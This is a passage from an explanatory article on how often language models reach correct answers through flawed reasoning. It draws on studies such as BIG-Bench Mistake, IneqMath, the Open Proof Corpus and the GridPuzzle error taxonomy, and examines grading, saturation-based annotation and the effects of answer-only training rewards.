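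Gabay and colleagues conclude from this that the contrast between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse. They prefer to speak of pattern-based reasoning, in which a model matches a problem to a familiar template and applies its solution. They treat memorisation as the extreme case, where the model has seen the exact problem. The evidence for this is mixed because, as they acknowledge, puzzles with partial views are also harder. The counting rule is a correct theorem about the standard puzzle, so using it there is not a mistake, and a mathematician who knew the rule would use it too.

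When the characters had partial views, the small model GPT-5-nano did better with the familiar classic stories, but GPT-5 did better with the new ones. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the classic stories may have led GPT-5 to apply knowledge of the standard puzzle that no longer held.

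## How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning

Shortcuts and memorised solutions show that a model can be right for bad reasons, but not how often this happens. In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA 137B, a Google language model, had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem. The logic and arithmetic were correct in 48 of them, and the other two reached the right number by coincidence. That puts the rate of flawed reasoning at 4%, although with only 50 chains the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%.

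The result is reassuring, but it comes from a favourable case, because the answers were numbers, which are hard to get right by chance. LaMDA solved only about 14% of the problems, so if all its wrong answers came from flawed chains, roughly one flawed chain in 150 ended in a right answer. Luck plays a larger part in the many puzzles that have only a few possible answers.

### A minimum rate for five puzzle-like tasks

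*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 reasoning chains by Google's PaLM 2 with the first error in each one marked. Its counts of wrong answers and flawed chains can be used to calculate a minimum rate at which right answers come with flawed reasoning.

In the logical deduction task, the model works out the order of some objects from clues. Of 300 reasoning chains, 255 had wrong answers and 294 contained a mistake. Even if all 255 wrong-answer chains contained a mistake, the other 39 flawed chains must be among the 45 with right answers. So at least 39 of those 45 right answers (about 87%) came with flawed reasoning. The same subtraction works for three of the other four tasks.

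| Task | Wrong answers | Chains with a mistake | Right answers | Right answers with a mistake (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 255 | 294 | 45 | 39 (87%) |
| Dyck languages (closing open brackets in order) | 504 | 650 | 482 | 146 (30%) |
| Word sorting | 255 | 266 | 45 | 11 (24%) |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 255 | 260 | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| Multistep arithmetic | 255 | 238 | 45 | 0 |

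The number of flawed chains with right answers is M − W + u, where M is the number of chains with a marked mistake, W is the number of wrong answers, and u is the number of wrong-answer chains with no marked mistake. The minimum, M − W, assumes that u is zero. In multistep arithmetic M − W is −17, so u must be at least 17. Correct steps should not lead to a wrong answer, so in these chains either the annotators missed a mistake or the answer failed the exact-match test for another reason, such as its format. If the other tasks also contain chains like this, their true rates are higher than the minimum.

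These figures are rough. With 45 right answers per task, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way, and Tyen and colleagues chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on. Even within one task, the rate depends on which chains are counted. For Dyck languages, they drew a smaller sample for some tests, and the minimum rate in that sample is 41 of 88, or 47%.

The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. In one word-sorting example, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step correctly puts "credulity" before "phone" and "phone" before "ponderosa", but leaves out "hypochlorite". The step is labeled a mistake, although the model's last line gives all four words in the right order. A more lenient reader might call the omission a slip and count the chain as sound.

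### Why the rate varies so much

A simple model shows what drives the rate. Suppose a language model writes a sound chain with probability s, and a sound chain always gives the right answer. Suppose a flawed chain gives the right answer with probability g. Then the share of right answers that come from flawed chains is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

If half the chains are sound and always reach the right answer, and a flawed chain has a one in four chance of being right, then 20% of right answers (0.125/0.625) come from flawed chains. If that chance is one in a hundred, the share drops to about 1%. The share also depends heavily on how often the model reasons soundly. With the chance back at one in four, the share is 69% for a model that writes sound chains 10% of the time and about 3% for one that writes them 90% of the time.

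Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to get right by luck. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took definitions of technical terms, altered some, and asked five models whether each was correct. The models were much better at rejecting the altered definitions than at accepting the genuine ones, and most tended to look for faults or even invent them. A model that rejects nearly everything will be right about nearly all the altered definitions, even if its reasons are wrong.

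But the number of options doesn't fully explain the rates. Logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects are both multiple-choice tasks with three, five or seven options, yet their minimum rates are 87% and 11%. Both tasks ask about a single object, so a chain can misplace the others and still reach the right answer. The rates may differ because tracking requires following only one swap at a time, while deduction requires combining several clues, which PaLM 2 probably seldom did correctly.

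### Inequalities with checkable answers

Newer models have been tested on mathematics. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced IneqMath, a test of 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. Proofs are hard to grade automatically, so the researchers turned each inequality into a question with a short answer. Some questions ask for the best possible constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b (the answer is 2). Others ask which relation holds between two expressions and offer six options. In both cases, models are prompted to give rigorous steps.

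One language model checks the final answer. Four other model-based judges each check for one kind of flaw: generalising from a few examples, leaving a logical gap, replacing exact values with approximations, and miscalculating. A solution counts towards "overall accuracy" only if it passes all five checks.

In one problem, five positive numbers a, b, c, d and e add up to 5, and the task is to find the smallest upper bound on abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab. OpenAI's o4-mini argued that the expression is symmetric, so its maximum must occur when all five numbers are equal. That gives 5, which is correct, but the argument is invalid because a symmetric expression can instead have its minimum when the numbers are equal. For example, if two non-negative numbers add up to 2, the sum of their squares is symmetric and is smallest when they are equal. In another case, GPT-4.1 tried a few sets of numbers,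 saw that the left side was never larger, and correctly chose "≤", but a few examples don't prove the inequality.

The official IneqMath leaderboard has results for models up to August 2025. Dividing overall accuracy by answer accuracy gives the share of right answers that passed the step checks, and the last column below shows the share that failed them.

| Model (token limit) | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with a flaw |
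|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (30,000) | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |
| o3-pro (40,000) | 68.5% | 46.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (30,000) | 68.0% | 43.5% | 36% |
| o3 (40,000) | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b (10,000) | 66.5% | 23.5% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode (30,000) | 73.0% | 15.5% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4 (10,000) | 47.5% | 5.5% | 88% |
| o1 (40,000) | 68.0% | 7.5% | 89% |
| Grok 4 (40,000) | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% |
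| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| Grok 3 mini (10,000) | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |

Answer accuracy on the leaderboard barely predicts which models write sound solutions. Grok 4 had the highest answer accuracy, but fewer than one in nine of its right answers passed the step checks. GPT-5 got fewer answers right but had almost six times as many fully sound solutions as Grok 4.

A small gap between the share of answers that are right and the share that are also soundly reasoned can mean that a model answers few hard questions. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of answers right, and 6.0% were both right and soundly reasoned. The model had probably run out of tokens on most problems and finished only the easy ones. With 30,000 tokens, it got ten times as many answers right, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose from 14% to 36%. That share also rose with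 the limit for o3 (from 43% to 49%) and GPT-5 (from 23% to 29%).

Some of the flaws may be in the write-up rather than the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release its models' full reasoning, so for those models the judges see only the final solution. A model might have justified a step in its reasoning and then left the justification out of the solution. That seems most plausible for logical gaps, which the judges found in 86% of Grok 4's solutions. Still, the prompt asked for rigorous steps, and a reader who needs a proof can't use a justification that isn't in the solution.

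The step judges also make errors. On 80 solutions that people had labelled, the four judges agreed with the human labels 91%, 96%, 96% and 71% of the time. The least accurate, the calculation judge, rarely finds fault with the stronger models, so it has little effect on their scores. A solution must pass all four checks, so if each judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% would fail. That could explain a good part of GPT-5's 29%, but it is far less than Grok 4's 89%.

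### Proofs graded by people

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used human graders instead. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. For 112 contest problems with short answers, the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer, generating new ones where necessary, and the judges decided whether each solution was a valid proof.

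Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Their average answer accuracy across the four contests that supplied the problems was almost equal, at 86.2% for Gemini and 87.6% for o3, as reproduced in *The Mathematician's Assistant* (Henkel, 2025). If the drops are in percentage points, as these averages suggest, about 9% of Gemini's right answers and 32% of o3's came with an invalid proof.

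Gemini also does better than o3 on IneqMath, but the shares of right answers with flawed reasoning are much higher there, at 36% for Gemini and 49% for o3. The two studies use different problems and grading standards. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to accept any proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, so a proof with a small miscalculation or an easily repaired omission could still pass. On IneqMath, one such flaw is enough to fail a solution. In the Dekoninck study, invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

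By 2026, tests of this kind had moved on to research mathematics. First Proof sets problems that require a complete proof. In its first round, according to The Sociable, models such as Gemini 3.0 Deepthink and GPT-5.2 Pro confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs held up when experts checked them. In the second round, Nature reports, the best system solved six of ten problems. It came from a team at ETH Zurich, which had all three major chatbots vet or improve ChatGPT's answers. The two rounds used different problems, so comparing their results gives only a rough measure of progress. Neither result shows how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning, because a proof problem has no separate short answer that a model could get right by luck.

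### The case for scoring only answers

Scoring final answers takes almost no effort, and graders rarely disagree about whether an answer matches. The final-answer judge on IneqMath agreed with people on every labelled solution. Grading proofs takes longer and produces more disagreement. Dekoninck and colleagues needed four weeks for their grading, and two judges grading the same proof disagreed 9.6% of the time. From this the researchers estimate that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time.

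A 5% grading error rate matters a lot when the gap is small. If judges mislabel 5% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, a model whose proofs were all valid would still appear to have 5% invalid. Correcting for this lowers Gemini's share of invalid proofs from about 9% to about 5%, but o3's only from 32% to 30%. For the best models, then, a step-checked score may reflect grading errors almost as much as the quality of the reasoning.

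The gap may also shrink as models improve. The formula above implies this, since fewer flawed chains leave fewer chances to be right by luck. Among OpenAI's models on IneqMath, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 92% for GPT-4o to 89% for o1, 49% for o3 and 29% for GPT-5. If this continued, answer accuracy would become a good substitute for checking steps.

This pattern doesn't hold across developers. Grok 4 got more answers right than any OpenAI model, but its share of right answers with flawed reasoning was about the same as o1's. The IneqMath project page also reports that answer accuracy rises steadily with model size while overall accuracy levels off. The page draws a similar conclusion about longer reasoning, but that conclusion looks less secure. Raising the token limit from 10,000 to 40,000 didn't improve o1's overall accuracy, but it raised o3's from 21% to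 37%.

Cost is also a weaker objection to grading the reasoning than it used to be. An IneqMath evaluation costs around $25, or about 12 cents per solution, because models do the judging. Final-answer scores still seem adequate for tracking one developer's progress on questions whose answers are hard to guess, but they are a poor way to choose between models when someone will rely on the proof.

### Training on right answers

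Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for its final answer alone, so o4-mini's bad symmetry argument would earn full reward, as would the puzzle chain that put Cal in Oslo without ruling out Ana. The share of rewarded chains that are flawed is therefore the same as the share of right answers that come with flawed reasoning. If someone had trained PaLM 2 on its right answers in logical deduction, at least 39 of every 45 rewarded chains would have contained a mistake.

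There is nevertheless a reasonable argument that such training improves the steps. Suppose a sound chain reaches the right answer with probability a and a flawed one with a lower probability b. Training methods of this kind make chains more likely when their reward is above average. If a share s of chains are sound, the average reward is sa + (1 − s)b, so on average sound chains score (1 − s)(a − b) above it and flawed chains score s(a − b) below it. Sound chains therefore become more common even if nobody checks the steps.

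Only 6 of the 300 logical deduction chains had no marked mistake. If all six had right answers, keeping only the chains with right answers would raise the share of sound chains from 2% to 13%, but the great majority of the chains kept would still be flawed. The effect also depends on the difference between a and b. Filtering barely reduces the use of a shortcut that works almost as often as sound reasoning, and it increases the use of a shortcut that works more often than the model's attempts at sound reasoning.

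Comparing two DeepSeek models on the IneqMath leaderboard is a rough test. Both build on the same base model, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length, largely by rewarding right answers. The last four rows show the share of all solutions, right or wrong, that passed each step check.

| | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (40,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 54.5% | 73.0% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 7.0% | 9.5% |
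| No generalising from examples | 17.5% | 49.0% |
| No logical gap | 15.0% | 52.0% |
| No unjustified approximation | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| No calculation error | 94.5% | 92.5% |

In both models, about 87% of right answers had flawed reasoning, but the kinds of flaws differed. R1 left far fewer logical gaps and relied less on examples, but it made unjustified approximations much more often. Rewarding right answers might well have this effect, since an approximation that leads to the right constant isn't penalized. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models' training also differs in other ways, but it counts against both the claim that answer rewards fix the reasoning steps and the claim that they leave them unchanged.

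Knowing the answer also does little to help a model check steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, to find faulty steps with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Across three kinds of fault for each model, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the other showed a significant but tiny one. When the models wrote their own chains, having the answer improved automatic quality scores consistently on only one of four datasets. Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning and don't come from uncertainty about the answer. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because giving a model the answer in a prompt is quite different from training it on thousands of answers.

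In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) tried to remove bad chains during training. They started from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that updates the model on every chain it has just generated. Before each update, they compared the direction in which each chain would move the model's parameters with the direction favoured by a set of solutions that people preferred. They discarded chains for which the two directions opposed each other (their dot product was negative) and gave more weight to the remaining chains that aligned better.

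Training with Shu and colleagues' filter raised exact-match accuracy by 5.7 to 12.6 points over ordinary PPO across five models on GSM8K, the set of school problems that Wei and colleagues used. Shu and colleagues also report fewer chains that reach right answers through flawed reasoning. The accuracy gain can't all be credited to removing these chains, because the filter also discards redundant chains and uses worked solutions that PPO's updates don't.

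## Building an error taxonomy by reading reasoning chains

To learn what went wrong in flawed chains, and not just how many there are, researchers can read a sample without a checklist, describe every mistake, and sort the descriptions into categories. Working without a checklist lets them record kinds of flaw they didn't expect, whereas the IneqMath judges each look for one of four known kinds and would miss any other. The resulting categories form an error taxonomy, a fixed set of labels that people or programs can then apply to other chains.

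Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, built an error taxonomy for logic grid puzzles by reading reasoning chains. Their dataset, GridPuzzle, contains 274 puzzles from the website Puzzle Baron. The puzzles come in five grid sizes, from 3 × 4 to 4 × 6, and three levels of difficulty, except that the largest size has no hard puzzles. The researchers asked five models to solve every puzzle step by step and then give the solution in a table, and they scored the table by exact match.

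GPT-4-Turbo did best, with 14 correct tables (5.1%). Claude 3 Opus got 10, Gemini-Pro 4, Llama-2-13B 1 and Mistral-7B none. These models date from April 2024 or earlier, and the scores are now out of date, since o1 later solved most of the puzzles in ZebraLogic. A test that nearly every chain fails is convenient for studying errors, but the resulting taxonomy describes chains that failed. Errors typical of chains that reach the right table had little chance to appear.

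### From sentences to categories

Tyagi and colleagues treated each sentence in a chain as a step. To keep the analysis simple, they marked at most one premise (the information the sentence starts from) and one conclusion (the information it derives) per sentence. If a sentence opens with "so" or "therefore" and gives no premise, the previous conclusion serves as its premise. They then judged the premise and the conclusion separately as right or wrong, which gives four categories, and added a fifth for sentences that conclude nothing. The examples below use the Ana-Ben-Cal puzzle, in which Ana has tea and Lima, Ben has water and Rome, and Cal has coffee and Oslo.

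| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No conclusion: the sentence repeats a clue or an earlier result | The person from Oslo drinks coffee. |
| RR | Right premise, right conclusion | Ana is not from Oslo or Rome, so she is from Lima. |
| RW | Right premise, wrong conclusion | Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo. |
| WW | Wrong premise, wrong conclusion | Ana is from Oslo, so she drinks coffee. |
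| WR | Wrong premise, right conclusion | Ana is from Oslo, so Ben is not. |

To find out why premises and conclusions were wrong, the researchers first read 30 chains, the five models' solutions to six puzzles, and named and sorted the errors they found. They then read another 30 chains, revised the categories to fit any new errors, and repeated this until they had read 150 chains and no new type of error appeared. This produced nine subcategories: 1 to 3 for premises taken directly from a clue, 4 to 6 for premises the model derived, and a to c for conclusions.

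| Code | Name | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucination | The premise distorts a clue or makes one up | The third clue puts Ben in Oslo, so Ben drinks coffee. |
| 2 | Incomplete information | The premise quotes a clue correctly, but the clue is not enough for the conclusion | Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is. |
| 3 | Assumption | The premise is neither in the clues nor derived from them, and often begins with "let's assume" | Let's assume Ben is from Lima, so Ana is from Oslo. |
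| 4 | Error propagation | The premise comes from an earlier wrong conclusion | Ana is from Oslo (as an earlier step wrongly concluded), so she drinks coffee. |
| 5 | Incomplete information | A derived premise is not enough for the conclusion | Cal drinks coffee, so Ben drinks water. |
| 6 | Wrong assumption | The model openly makes an assumption but derives it incorrectly | Cal drinks coffee, so we can assume Ben drinks tea, which leaves water for Ana. |
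| a | Wrong reasoning | The conclusion is wrong for any reason that b and c don't cover | Ana drinks tea, so she is not from Lima. |
| b | Error propagation | The conclusion is wrong only because the premise is | Ana is from Oslo, so she drinks coffee. |
| c | Wrong elimination | The model fails to rule out all the options that don't fit | Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo. |

A sentence with a wrong premise and a wrong conclusion gets two codes, such as 4b. The nine subcategories have seven distinct names, because "incomplete information" and "error propagation" each appear twice.

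The codes are most useful when one mistake leads to others. In "Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo", the clue leaves both Oslo and Lima open, and the model should have ruled out Oslo by comparing Ana's tea with Oslo's coffee. Suppose it carries on from there:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo. | RW-c |
| Since Ana is from Oslo, she drinks coffee. | WW-4b |
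| Since Ana is from Oslo, Ben is from Lima or Rome. | WR-4 |
| Since Ana is from Oslo, Cal is from Rome. | WW-4c |
| Ana has Oslo and Cal has Rome, so Ben is from Lima. | WW-4b |

All five sentences are faulty and all three people are placed in the wrong city, but the model made only two new mistakes. The first is the failed elimination at the start, and the second is the sentence about Cal, who could still be from Lima even if Ana were from Oslo. The other three sentences are valid inferences from a false premise, and the one about Ben's two options reaches a true conclusion. Readers can tell all this from the codes, because a 4 marks an inherited premise and an a or c marks a new mistake in the conclusion.

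### When to stop reading

The rule of reading until nothing new appears comes from qualitative social research, where it is called saturation and interviewers use it to decide when they have talked to enough people. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, trace it to a 1967 book by the sociologists Glaser and Strauss and find that researchers now use the word in four senses. The GridPuzzle rule matches the sense in which analysis stops once it yields no new codes or themes. Saunders and colleagues point out that saturation, in every sense, is a prediction about data that nobody has examined.

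Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, break the rule into three numbers that a study can report. The base size is how much material the researcher reads before testing for saturation, the run length is how much more they read to look for anything new, and the threshold is how much new information the run may contain. Guest and colleagues tried base sizes of four to six interviews, runs of two or three, and thresholds of 5% and zero. GridPuzzle used a run of 30 chains and a threshold of zero, which is strict by comparison. Guest and colleagues warn that meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee saturation.

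If an error occurs in a share p of chains, and chains are independent, the chance that none of n chains contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of chains with the error | Chance of missing it in 30 chains | Chance of missing it in 150 chains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | almost none |
| 5% | 21% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 1% | 74% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 94% | 74% |

So 150 chains are enough to find almost any common error, but a sample of that size has roughly a one in five chance of missing an error that affects one chain in a hundred. Such an error would occur about 14 times in the full set of 1,370 chains (five models times 274 puzzles). Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, used simulations to reach a similar conclusion, that the sample a researcher needs depends more on how likely each code is to turn up than on how many codes there are.

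The calculation also understates GridPuzzle's chance of missing a mistake, because its chains were not independent. Five models solved the same six puzzles in the first batch. If later batches followed the same pattern, the 150 chains covered only 30 puzzles, with 30 chains from each model. A mistake that only GPT-4-Turbo makes, in 5% of its chains, would then have a 21% chance of being missed.

Another weakness is that the code for wrong reasoning covers every wrong conclusion that the other two codes don't. Every wrong conclusion therefore fits the taxonomy, and a new type appears only if the annotators decide that some errors in this catch-all deserve their own name. Saunders and colleagues make the general point that saturation follows directly from the researchers' coding decisions, so it isn't independent evidence that those decisions were good. The stopping rule is more informative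 for premises, which have no catch-all.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) also updated its taxonomy until no new errors appeared, using 120 chains from four models answering the same 30 questions. The chains contained about 537 steps, or four to five each, while GridPuzzle chains averaged between 15 and 24 steps, depending on the model. Reasoning models write far longer chains, and a taxonomy built from short chains may lack labels for the errors in long ones.

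*TopoBench* (2026), a test built on spatial puzzles such as Bridges and Flow Free, has eleven error categories. One is repeated reasoning, in which the model goes through nearly the same moves again from the same position. Another is state-tracking failure, in which the board the model describes no longer matches the moves it has made. GridPuzzle has neither category. Reading more chains might not have revealed repetition, because annotators who judge one sentence at a time can find nothing wrong with a true sentence that is repeated. *TopoBench* also separates errors that plausibly cause a failure from those that are symptoms of it, which GridPuzzle does only through its codes for propagated errors.

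### What the annotators were told

The appendix to the GridPuzzle paper contains a 12-step guideline for annotators. Its most important instruction is to mark a premise or conclusion as wrong "only when it violates the data given in the correct solution". Annotators choose one of the five main labels on this basis alone and consult the subcategories afterwards. The guideline also tells them they don't have to solve the puzzle.

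This makes the work quicker and the judgments easier to check, but the labels then measure whether steps are true, not whether they are valid. "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" has a true premise and a true conclusion, so the guideline labels it RR, even though the model never ruled out Ana. "Ana is not from Rome, so she is from Oslo" contains the same mistake. In both sentences, the model picks one of two remaining options without ruling out the other. It happens to be right about Cal and wrong about Ana, so only the sentence about Ana counts as an error.

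The guideline also conflicts with the taxonomy. "Incomplete information" is a reason for calling a premise wrong, but code 2 applies only when the premise quotes a clue correctly. A correctly quoted clue can't contradict the solution, so an annotator who follows the guideline literally could never use code 2.

The annotators did use it. The appendix includes a GPT-4 chain that they labelled by hand. In the problem, four people on four diets lost 3, 5, 7 and 9 pounds. In the solution, Raymond lost 3 on the vegan diet, Wesley 5 on the gluten-free diet, Stuart 7 on the caveman diet and Tom 9 on the dairy-free diet. The annotators marked four of the chain's twelve sentences as faulty, but three of those labels don't follow from the guideline.

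| Argument of the sentence | Published label | Label under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Wesley lost 5, Stuart lost 7 and the vegan lost 3, so Tom, the only person left, lost 9 | WR-2 | RR |
| Tom lost 9 and only the dairy-free diet is left for Wesley, so Tom is on the gluten-free diet | RW-c | WW |
| Wesley is on the dairy-free diet and Tom on the gluten-free diet, so Raymond lost 3 and is vegan | WW-4b | WR |

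The sentence about Tom's weight loss leaves out Raymond, just as the puzzle chain left out Ana. The three facts it cites and its conclusion are all true, but the annotators evidently noticed a gap in the inference. Their label is more informative than the one the guideline prescribes. The label on the last sentence looks like a mistake, because the sentence's conclusion about Raymond matches the solution.

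The sentence about Tom's diet shows the problem with allowing only one premise per sentence. It relies on a true claim (Tom lost 9 pounds) and a false one (only the dairy-free diet is left for Wesley), and the guideline has no rule for combining them into a single verdict. Grid puzzles often need steps like this, since most deductions combine a clue with an earlier conclusion. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by listing all the premises of each step. They used o1-preview to make the lists for their mathematics chains, and people who inspected 71 of the lists disagreed with only four. That suggests the more detailed method is practical, although a person checking a finished list may overlook a missing premise.

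The boundary between RR and NC also shifts between examples. In the chain about diets, "From clue 3, we know Stuart lost 7 lbs" is labelled RR. In another hand-labelled example from the same paper, "From clue 6, we know that the 1984 bottle is a gewurztraminer" is labelled NC because it repeats the clue. This doesn't affect the number of errors, but it affects how much of a chain appears to be reasoning.

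Tyagi and colleagues don't report how often their human annotators agreed. Five people did the labelling and cross-examined one another's annotations to resolve discrepancies, so the final set of labels doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. An agreement figure would have helped, because a few conflicting labels in two examples don't reveal the error rate across all 150 chains. Later studies did measure agreement. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who include several of the GridPuzzle researchers, report that pairs of their annotators agreed 89% to 93% of the time.

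Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also revised the taxonomy. Their annotators check whether the conclusion follows from the premise, which the GridPuzzle guideline doesn't ask for. But their category definitions still refer to "correct" and "incorrect" conclusions, which confuses validity with truth. For example, in the step "Ana is from Oslo, so she drinks coffee", the inference could be valid even though the premise and conclusion are both false. The instructions for their model annotator (a language model that labels steps in place of a person) would still classify this step as "fortuitous correctness", because they apply that label whenever a conclusion follows from a wrong premise. Recording truth and validity as separate judgments would remove the confusion.

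### What the labels showed

Tyagi and colleagues had GPT-4o label the 1,370 chains using the taxonomy because there were too many to label by hand. The figures below therefore include GPT-4o's labeling mistakes.

| Model | Steps | NC | RR | RW | WW | WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 5,662 | 35.6% | 46.7% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4,295 | 41.3% | 33.5% | 17.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
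| Gemini-Pro | 4,084 | 55.2% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6,491 | 36.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,287 | 35.8% | 16.6% | 23.8% | 22.9% | 0.8% |

Steps that repeated something (NC) or were correct (RR) made up between 52% (Mistral) and 82% (GPT-4-Turbo) of each model's steps. But a model can hardly make a mistake when it copies a clue, so counting restatements makes a chain look better than it is. Among the steps that draw a conclusion, the share labelled RR is 72% for GPT-4-Turbo, 57% for Claude, 45% for Llama, 32% for Gemini and 26% for Mistral. Gemini does worse than Llama on this measure, although it solved four puzzles and Llama solved one.

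According to Tyagi and colleagues, most steps can be correct even though nearly every table is wrong because correct steps come mainly in the first half of a chain and errors in the second. They give no figures, but one would expect this pattern, since chains usually start by going through the clues, and an error carried over from an earlier step can only appear after that step.

The length of the chains would be enough to explain the low scores, regardless of which steps were faulty. GPT-4-Turbo wrote an average of 20.7 steps per puzzle, and 17.7% of its steps were faulty. If errors occurred independently, the share of chains with no faulty step would be 0.823^20.7, or about 2%. GPT-4-Turbo solved 5.1% of the puzzles, probably because errors lead to further errors in the same chain, which leaves more of the other chains without any.

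The paper describes wrong reasoning and wrong elimination as the dominant errors. Its heat maps show the number of steps with each label, and the totals across the five models don't quite match that description.

| Label | Steps |
|---|---|
| RW-a (right premise, wrong reasoning) | 3,528 |
| WW-4b (inherited premise, and a conclusion wrong because of it) | 1,473 |
| RW-c (right premise, wrong elimination) | 759 |
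| WW-4a (inherited premise, wrong reasoning) | 747 |
| WW-4c (inherited premise, wrong elimination) | 266 |
| WW-1a (hallucinated premise, wrong reasoning) | 260 |
| All other errors | 595 |

Errors inherited from an earlier step were almost twice as common as wrong eliminations from a correct premise. Tyagi and colleagues' description holds for steps with a correct premise, and it makes sense to concentrate on those because fixing the original mistake would remove most of the inherited ones. About a third of all wrong conclusions rested on a premise with code 4.

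The catch-all category, "wrong reasoning", is a bigger obstacle to using these results. It accounts for 63% of wrong conclusions across all premise types. The label means that the conclusion was false, that a false premise was not the only cause, and that the problem was not a failed elimination. It doesn't distinguish a subtraction error from a reversed comparison or a misread "either… or". Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that mapping the categories to formal logic would allow finer distinctions.

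Only 135 of the 24,819 steps had a wrong premise and a right conclusion. Of these, 17 carried a code for incomplete information, the label that the hand annotators gave to the sentence about Tom's weight loss. GPT-4o probably applied the guideline as written and counted most true but unjustified claims as RR, though the models may have seldom made such claims. The RR column is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of steps that were both true and justified.

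Another 97 of the 135 had code 3, for assumptions. Some of these may be sound proofs by contradiction, because an annotator who judges one sentence at a time can mistake the opening supposition for a wrong assumption.

Other failures don't appear in any sentence that could be labelled. In one puzzle about hotel guests, Llama-2-13B correctly repeated the clue that Underwood is in room 114, then wrongly decided that Underwood was staying for two days. Its chain ended with a partly filled table in which several entries read "not mentioned". The final answer filled in the gaps and changed Underwood's room to 314 and the stay to four days. No step in the chain supports either change, so labelling every sentence correctly would not explain the final answer, which also contradicts a clue the model had just repeated.

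### Warning the models about their errors

Tyagi and colleagues tested whether naming a model's common errors in the prompt would reduce them, using GPT-4-Turbo on the 60 smallest puzzles. They added precautions based on the taxonomy to several existing prompting methods. They also designed their own method, Feedback-Learning, whose prompt lists mistakes the model often makes, such as wrong reasoning and error propagation, along with guidelines for avoiding them. The prompt also includes instructions to check each step and redo any that seem wrong.

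| Prompt | What the model does | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Solves the puzzle step by step | 12 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan and then follows it | 9 |
| Self-correct | Solves, suggests corrections and solves again | 10 |
| Self-discover | Chooses reasoning methods, turns them into a plan and follows it | 13 |
| Feedback-Learning | Solves with a list of its usual errors and some remedies | 10 |
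| Program-of-Thought | Writes a program to solve the puzzle | 10 |

The paper gives no unit for accuracy in this table. The numbers must be counts rather than percentages, because no whole number of puzzles out of 60 rounds to 9% (five is 8.3% and six is 10%). The baseline therefore solved 12 of 60 puzzles, or 20%. This fits the main experiment, where GPT-4-Turbo solved 14 puzzles in all, and would leave two solved among the 214 larger ones.

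None of the methods clearly helped. With 60 puzzles and a 20% success rate, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about three puzzles, so scores from 9 to 13 are compatible with no effect, a small improvement, or a small loss. The warnings probably did not solve the problem, since a method that doubled the success rate would solve about 24 puzzles on average.

Most of the methods also combine the warnings with something else, so it is hard to isolate the warnings' effect. Feedback-Learning comes closest to testing them directly, and Program-of-Thought is the furthest from doing so. A real program could check every possible table for a puzzle of this size almost instantly, but the researchers worried that the models' code would contain errors, so they asked a language model to carry out the program instead of running it in Python. The score of 10 therefore doesn't show how well the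 programs could have done.

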